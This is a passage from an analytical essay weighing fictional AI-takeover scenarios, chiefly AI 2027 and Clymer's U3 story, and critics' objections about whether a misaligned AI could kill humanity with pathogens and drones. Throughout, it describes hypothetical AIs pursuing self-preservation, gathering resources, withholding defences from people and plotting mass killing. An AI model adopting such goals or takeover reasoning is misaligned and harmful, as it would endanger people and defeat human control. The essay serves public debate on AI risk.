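Consensus-1 meets all four, mainly because its creators gave it the robot economy before the attack. U3 lacks the first and the last, and lacking the last endangers U3 itself. RAND expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the people who provide these need food and a reason to come to work. A plague that stopped the economy within a month would therefore stop most of U3's computers too.

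Clymer's answer, the protected workers in U3's hidden bases, might keep some computers running. But those workers would have to rebuild the supply chains for replacement chips and generators while missiles hit some of the sites. Killing 97% of humanity with hardly any robots in reserve is an enormous gamble for an AI that wants to survive. The AI's long wait in the race ending makes good sense by comparison.

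In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, since conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 Dutch inhabitants. Once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction over any length of time and by any method, including methods outside RAND's three.

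The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. When the city was bombed, a German army was already in the Netherlands, and the Dutch had good reason to expect more bombing. U3 has no significant army. In Clymer's story, it kills a fifth of humanity and still only Russia gives in. The argument works much better for the race ending, because humans have already lost control before anyone falls ill. If half a million people survived the attack in remote valleys, Consensus-1 could spend a century looking for them.

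A commenter under the Observatory's article complains that the article moves the goalposts, because RAND chose to study only extinction. That is a fair defense of the study, but Vermeer also argues that people shouldn't shut down AI development to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Loss of control matters to that decision even if some people survive it.

### A reason to kill

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) after Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over the world and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together would lead to the death of every human. He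 says he has never seen anyone do so with "nuance and sophistication". He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt, but finds their account of the extinction weak. He adds that people who predict a war between humans and machines know nothing about how war works and underestimate humanity.

People on both sides of this debate often leave out steps in their arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Pessimists gave an average of 5.85 premises for each conclusion, and optimists gave 5.47. On existential risk, the two camps mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts. For instance, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve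 and whether people could recover from a failure.

*AI 2027* explains the AI's motives more fully than Marcus gives such stories credit for. Training first gives the AI the character of a helpful and honest assistant. Later, habits that help with almost any task, such as gathering resources, become goals in their own right. The collective of Agent-4 copies wants to preserve itself, much as human organisations do, though a single copy doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time in its work. Agent-4 cares about people's preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. Kokotajlo and his colleagues present this as one specific hypothesis and say that nobody agrees on what goals early AIs would have.

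Indifference like that of builders toward ants would account for Consensus-1 taking land that people need, and for enormous numbers of deaths. It wouldn't account for drones going after preppers in bunkers, who are in nobody's way. Builders kill the ants under a new road, but they don't search the forest for the rest. The AI would have a practical reason to target submarine crews, since they may carry nuclear missiles. To kill the harmless survivors too, it would need a further reason, such as wanting to remove even a tiny chance that they will cause trouble later. A very cautious AI might reason like that, and Consensus-1 is cautious, but its only stated motive is that people are an impediment.

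Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* presents the writer Gregory Stock's view that a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of people because they are such good servants. This fits U3's situation until robots can do the work. After that, being useful would no longer protect people from U3, and it would not protect them at all from Consensus-1, which has its robots before it attacks. Stock's view is also reassuring only about extinction, since a species of willing servants has already lost control.

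Once U3 has won, it no longer has a motive for mass killing, and its slight concern for people is enough for it to spare the survivors. Consensus-1 could spare people even more easily. It also has some interest in them, since it scans their brains and breeds human-like creatures, so it might have kept a few thousand humans alive.

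## What the bioweapon scene is meant to do

Buterin, Wilke and Kaveh treat the attack as a plan and look for the step that would fail. How much a failed step matters depends on what the scene is for, and the two stories have different stated aims.

### A forecast and a nightmare

Kokotajlo and his colleagues write in the introduction to *AI 2027* that their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that they aren't recommending or urging anything. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again, and they say they didn't steer towards any particular outcome. Kokotajlo had some reason to trust the method. In a rougher scenario he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he got many things wrong but foresaw export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in written steps.

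The forecasts in AI 2027 become less certain as the story goes on. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. It says progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than shown. By the time the committee votes on Agent-4, the story relies on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. AI 2027 compares this to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The bioweapon attack comes more than two and a half years after that vote.

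AI 2027 includes the scene anyway because the project "calls for concreteness". The team thinks much of the project's value would have been lost if they had only asserted that such an intelligent system would find a way to win.

Clymer makes a smaller claim for his story, which he calls "not a prediction" but a sample from the most devastating futures he finds plausible. He hopes that some foresight will keep it fictional. He got stuck when he reached the attack, because he knew little biology and the ending already seemed settled, with U3 like a chess grandmaster "up a queen". But he didn't want a "superintelligence of the gaps", which he compares to the god who resolves the plot of a Greek play. Part of him also refused to believe the ending until he could picture it.

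So he wrote one, then asked readers who think the experiments would take too long, or that governments would respond, to remember the difference between a Sunday afternoon blogger and U3. That answer relies on unexplained brilliance, which he won't use to end his story.

### The placeholder argument

Other people defend the scene in AI 2027 the same way. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A much stronger player will find some way to beat a weaker one, even if the weaker player can't tell in advance how.
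2. A superintelligence would be a much stronger player than humanity.
3. If it wanted people out of the way, it would therefore find a way to remove them.
4. Human writers can't know which way it would choose, so the bioweapon stands in for whatever the AI would really do.
5. Showing that the bioweapon would fail therefore does little to show that people would survive.

In the comments under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Abram Demski argues that the AI's actual method would probably be better than any specific plan people can come up with. Another commenter, Cody Albert, says that a bioweapon is one method that is easy to imagine, and that demanding the likely method means asking the writers to think like a superintelligence, "which they clearly can't".

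Kokotajlo's gut feeling is that real events will be "a lot less... clean" than the story, because history is usually messy and chaotic. He says the team was under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He can imagine a messy war instead of a single strike, but he still thinks the situation would be grim because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

Starting resources matter a great deal. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player, so it is only safe to assume the stronger player will win if they don't begin too far behind. Consensus-1 begins with an army of robots. U3 has hardly any, and it is hard to see how that gives it an advantage comparable to an extra queen.

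Whether the last step holds depends on why the bioweapon fails. Wilke's trade-off between killing and spreading, if it exists, applies to viruses and would not stop a drone. Slow shipping, the risk of discovery and a loyal rival AI would hinder almost any plan, so if one of them stops the bioweapon, it will probably stop many of the alternatives too.

Buterin thinks people could resist hacking and mass persuasion as well as disease. Demski replies that AIs could withhold whichever defence mattered. This answers Buterin better than the placeholder argument does, because it explains why all the defences might fail together. Viliam, another commenter on the same post, says an AI could prepare several attacks and launch them at once. Defenders would then have to stop all of them, although the AI would also have more preparations to hide.

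Gavin Runeblade suspects that arguments about the mechanism are really arguments about how much smarter than humans the AI would be. I'm inclined to agree, 

since someone who accepts all five steps can lose every argument about a particular weapon and stay just as confident. There's nothing illogical about that, but the confidence then has to rest on the first two steps, which concern how much power extra intelligence buys in the real world. Chess is weak evidence on that point, because its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board.

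Treating the bioweapon as a placeholder is also awkward because Kokotajlo's team want people to be able to check years later whose predictions were right. Readers can check the dates, the capabilities and whether humans are still in control, but they can't check a placeholder. If an AI killed everyone with drones in 2031, it isn't clear whether the scene would count as correct.

### The odds of an exact story

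Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate how the probability shrinks as details are added.

| What happens | Chance, given the line above | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes control of the world | – | 20% |
| It then kills nearly everyone | 50% | 10% |
| It does so mainly with pathogens | 30% | 3% |
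| It does so as in AI 2027, with silent spread, a chemical trigger and drones | 10% | 0.3% |

On these numbers, the killing is more than thirty times as likely as the scene that illustrates it. Proof that pathogens could never kill on this scale would leave the chance of mass killing at 10% if the AI would always have found another method, and lower it to 7% if it would never have found one. The placeholder argument holds up well in both cases, but only because pathogens account for a modest share of the killing. For an AI with hardly any robots, like U3, that share might be nearer 90%, and the same proof could cut the risk from 10% to 1%.

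In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus accuses Kokotajlo's team of exploiting people's tendency to find a story more likely when it has more detail. He cites the Linda problem, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a socially committed woman named Linda. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Marcus regards AI 2027 as an effective thriller made to look like science with interactive graphs and plenty of citations, and complains that it neither seriously analyses alternatives nor gives probabilities for them.

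Marcus then supposes that the story needs eight independent things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, which he calls generous, and multiplies them to get about one in 26 billion. That result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure. At 50% each, the answer would be about 0.4%, and at 80% it would be about 17%. The steps also aren't independent, since an AI that does research better than people makes the next AI more likely. And as Marcus says, a step that arrives late delays the story but doesn't rule it out.

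His total also covers the whole story, including the domesticated human-like creatures. That story can be very unlikely even if the chance of extinction is substantial, as the table shows.

The complaint about missing probabilities is partly fair. The team published estimates of when AI would match the best programmers, in an appendix that Marcus calls thoughtful, though he notes that only one of the three forecasts gave even a 50% chance by 2027. He finds no similar estimates for the political choices or the machines' motives, though the killing depends on both. Marcus expected the timetable to slip by years or even decades, which the team hasn't accepted. According to Wennerberg, the team still forecast in its November 2026 update that, on the current path, an AI would be able to match a leading laboratory's researchers in 2027.

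Max Harms accepts the point about detail but still expects the worst. He was speaking for himself in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. He calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and thinks the slowdown ending relies on wildly optimistic miracles. But he finds the scenario "unrealistically smooth" because a story that always takes the most plausible next step leaves out the wars, terrorist attacks and sudden new laws that happen in real life. Adding a few such events would make the scenario more realistic in its weirdness, but it would also make that exact story even less likely.

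Such surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up, so Harms thinks a single most likely story will usually be too fast. In his own story, humans lose control mostly in 2028, but he puts the middle of the range around 2030 or 2031. He predicted that people would find AI 2027 too fast in hindsight. He agrees with AI 2027 about the outcome and the general route to it, but this adds little to the case that an AI would use a chemical spray.

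### What readers might take from it

Kaveh objects that extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then describe humanity's extinction in "two or three vague paragraphs". As a physicist, he finds this backwards, because for him the hard part is how and why a superintelligence would kill nearly everyone.

AI 2027 describes the killing in three sentences. It gives more detail about Chinese spies stealing Agent-2, with an explanatory box that estimates how many servers they would use and how long the theft would take. This is consistent with the weapon being only a placeholder. If it is, there is little point in researching it, and publishing a well-researched version would be a bad idea in any case. But for critics, those three sentences have come to represent the whole forecast, although its lead author says he simplified them for length. Buterin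 introduces them as the part where everyone dies, and Wennerberg quotes them in full to show what the AI Futures Project is afraid of.

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* recommends reading the work both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader. Marcus doesn't object to trying to convert readers, and he mostly approves of frightening people into action, but he thinks the fear is helping the wrong side. He considers stories about imminent superintelligence practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that it is close. He also thinks a plot built on conflict between the United States and China encourages hawks in both countries to give the companies more money and power.

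By September 2026 Marcus was putting this more strongly, writing that whenever "Doomers" scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists invest billions more, and that a decade of such talk had mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He may be right, but he doesn't separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the products, which investors can see for themselves.

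The technology critic Paris Marx goes further and, according to Wennerberg, has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" intended to hype the companies' products and play down more ordinary harms. Marcus doesn't accuse people of bad faith. He thinks there is good reason to believe that at least some of the companies mean what they say, and Wennerberg also takes safety researchers to be sincere. These judgments count against Marx's account of the motive but not against Marcus's argument, since a sincere warning can still attract investors.

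Buterin worries that readers will draw a different lesson. If they assume that a superintelligent AI can easily eliminate everyone else, they may conclude that all they can do is make sure the leading AI is benevolent. They may then want one well-meaning project to win the race, and good people may join the leading laboratory to help it win faster. He thinks this could make everyone less safe, because nobody could resist if the dominant AI turned out to be misaligned. He believes people can still change how easily the leading AI could eliminate everyone else.

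Kokotajlo agrees that building one dominant AI shouldn't be the only plan. He wants countries to regulate the technology together, which he says would create a single dominant power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. AI 2027 also says that its slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. Still, people survive only in that ending, and they do so because one American project gets its AI under control. A reader could easily conclude that building one dominant AI should be the only plan, an idea that worries Buterin and that neither man holds.

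### Inviting other stories

Kokotajlo's team hoped that people would attack the details. They planned to award thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios, and asked critics to branch off wherever they thought the story first went wrong. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Scott Alexander saying he wanted a scenario detailed enough that people would call it totally wrong "and write their own thing". Lunt thinks the forecast is way off, and published his own predictions so that he could fairly gloat at Christmas 2027.

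Harms's comments show what this can produce. Going through the scenario month by month, he disagrees with the decision to give one company a clear lead. He expects several companies to stay within a couple of months of each other, as researchers carry ideas between them when they change jobs or talk at parties. The dispute over whether rival AIs could protect people depends largely on that assumption about the lead, which a general warning about superintelligence wouldn't have exposed.

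Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to do the same in about five pages. He asked for one page on the defences people could start building now, another on where Buterin's version diverges from the original, and up to three on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over, ending around 2035. Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the loyal AI advisers, but said he hoped to be wrong. A reader, Shanzson, took up the challenge instead and wrote *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a version inspired by Buterin's ideas.

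The best case for including the bioweapon is that it gave Buterin a particular attack to stop. He could then list air filters, sensors and lamps as defenses, and Kokotajlo could ask who would install them.

Scenarios also make the events they describe feel more likely, as Marcus complains, and people who like scenarios know this. When Tom Davidson argued that humans might strike deals with misaligned AIs, Lukas Finnveden told him that a story in which they did might help the idea feel more intuitively likely. If a story can do that for an idea Finnveden doubts, it can do the same for the chemical spray in AI 2027. Finnveden and Kokotajlo suggest writing more stories with different endings, which would at least spread the effect over more outcomes.

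### In research and in the news

Scenarios like these can also be useful to people who don't believe them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts from a complaint much like Kaveh's, that discussions of extinction seldom set out concrete steps from today's AI to catastrophe. Chin maps an example scenario for each of six kinds of risk as a chain of causes. With biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin classes this as deliberate misuse by humans and treats sudden loss of control over an AI as a separate risk, but the attacks in both stories combine the two.

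Clymer's plot is easy to divide into steps in this way, and the steps suggest precautions, such as having outsiders repeat a company's safety experiments, guarding the model against theft or checking who really owns a laboratory. These precautions would be worth considering even if everything Clymer wrote about the pathogens were wrong. The race ending of AI 2027 is less useful here because nearly all its opportunities to intervene come before 2028.

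In September 2026, some news coverage left out the weapons. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes weeks of headlines that could make a reader think AI was about to wipe out humanity. The headlines came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and Evan Hubinger estimated the risk of extinction. Hubinger's post had 37 million views when Marcus reproduced it. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the number and Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives", but left out how anybody would die. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to hurt other people.

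Wennerberg thinks giving the number alone works badly. He writes that Hubinger reported the possible end of humanity as if it were a fun fact, and that the AI Futures Project's November update obscured the same danger with dry qualifiers. He finds the bioweapon passage more colourful, and the protesters' "AI WILL KILL US ALL" posters clearer still. But when he asked at a talk by Marx why people protesting against data centres and people worried about extinction have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.
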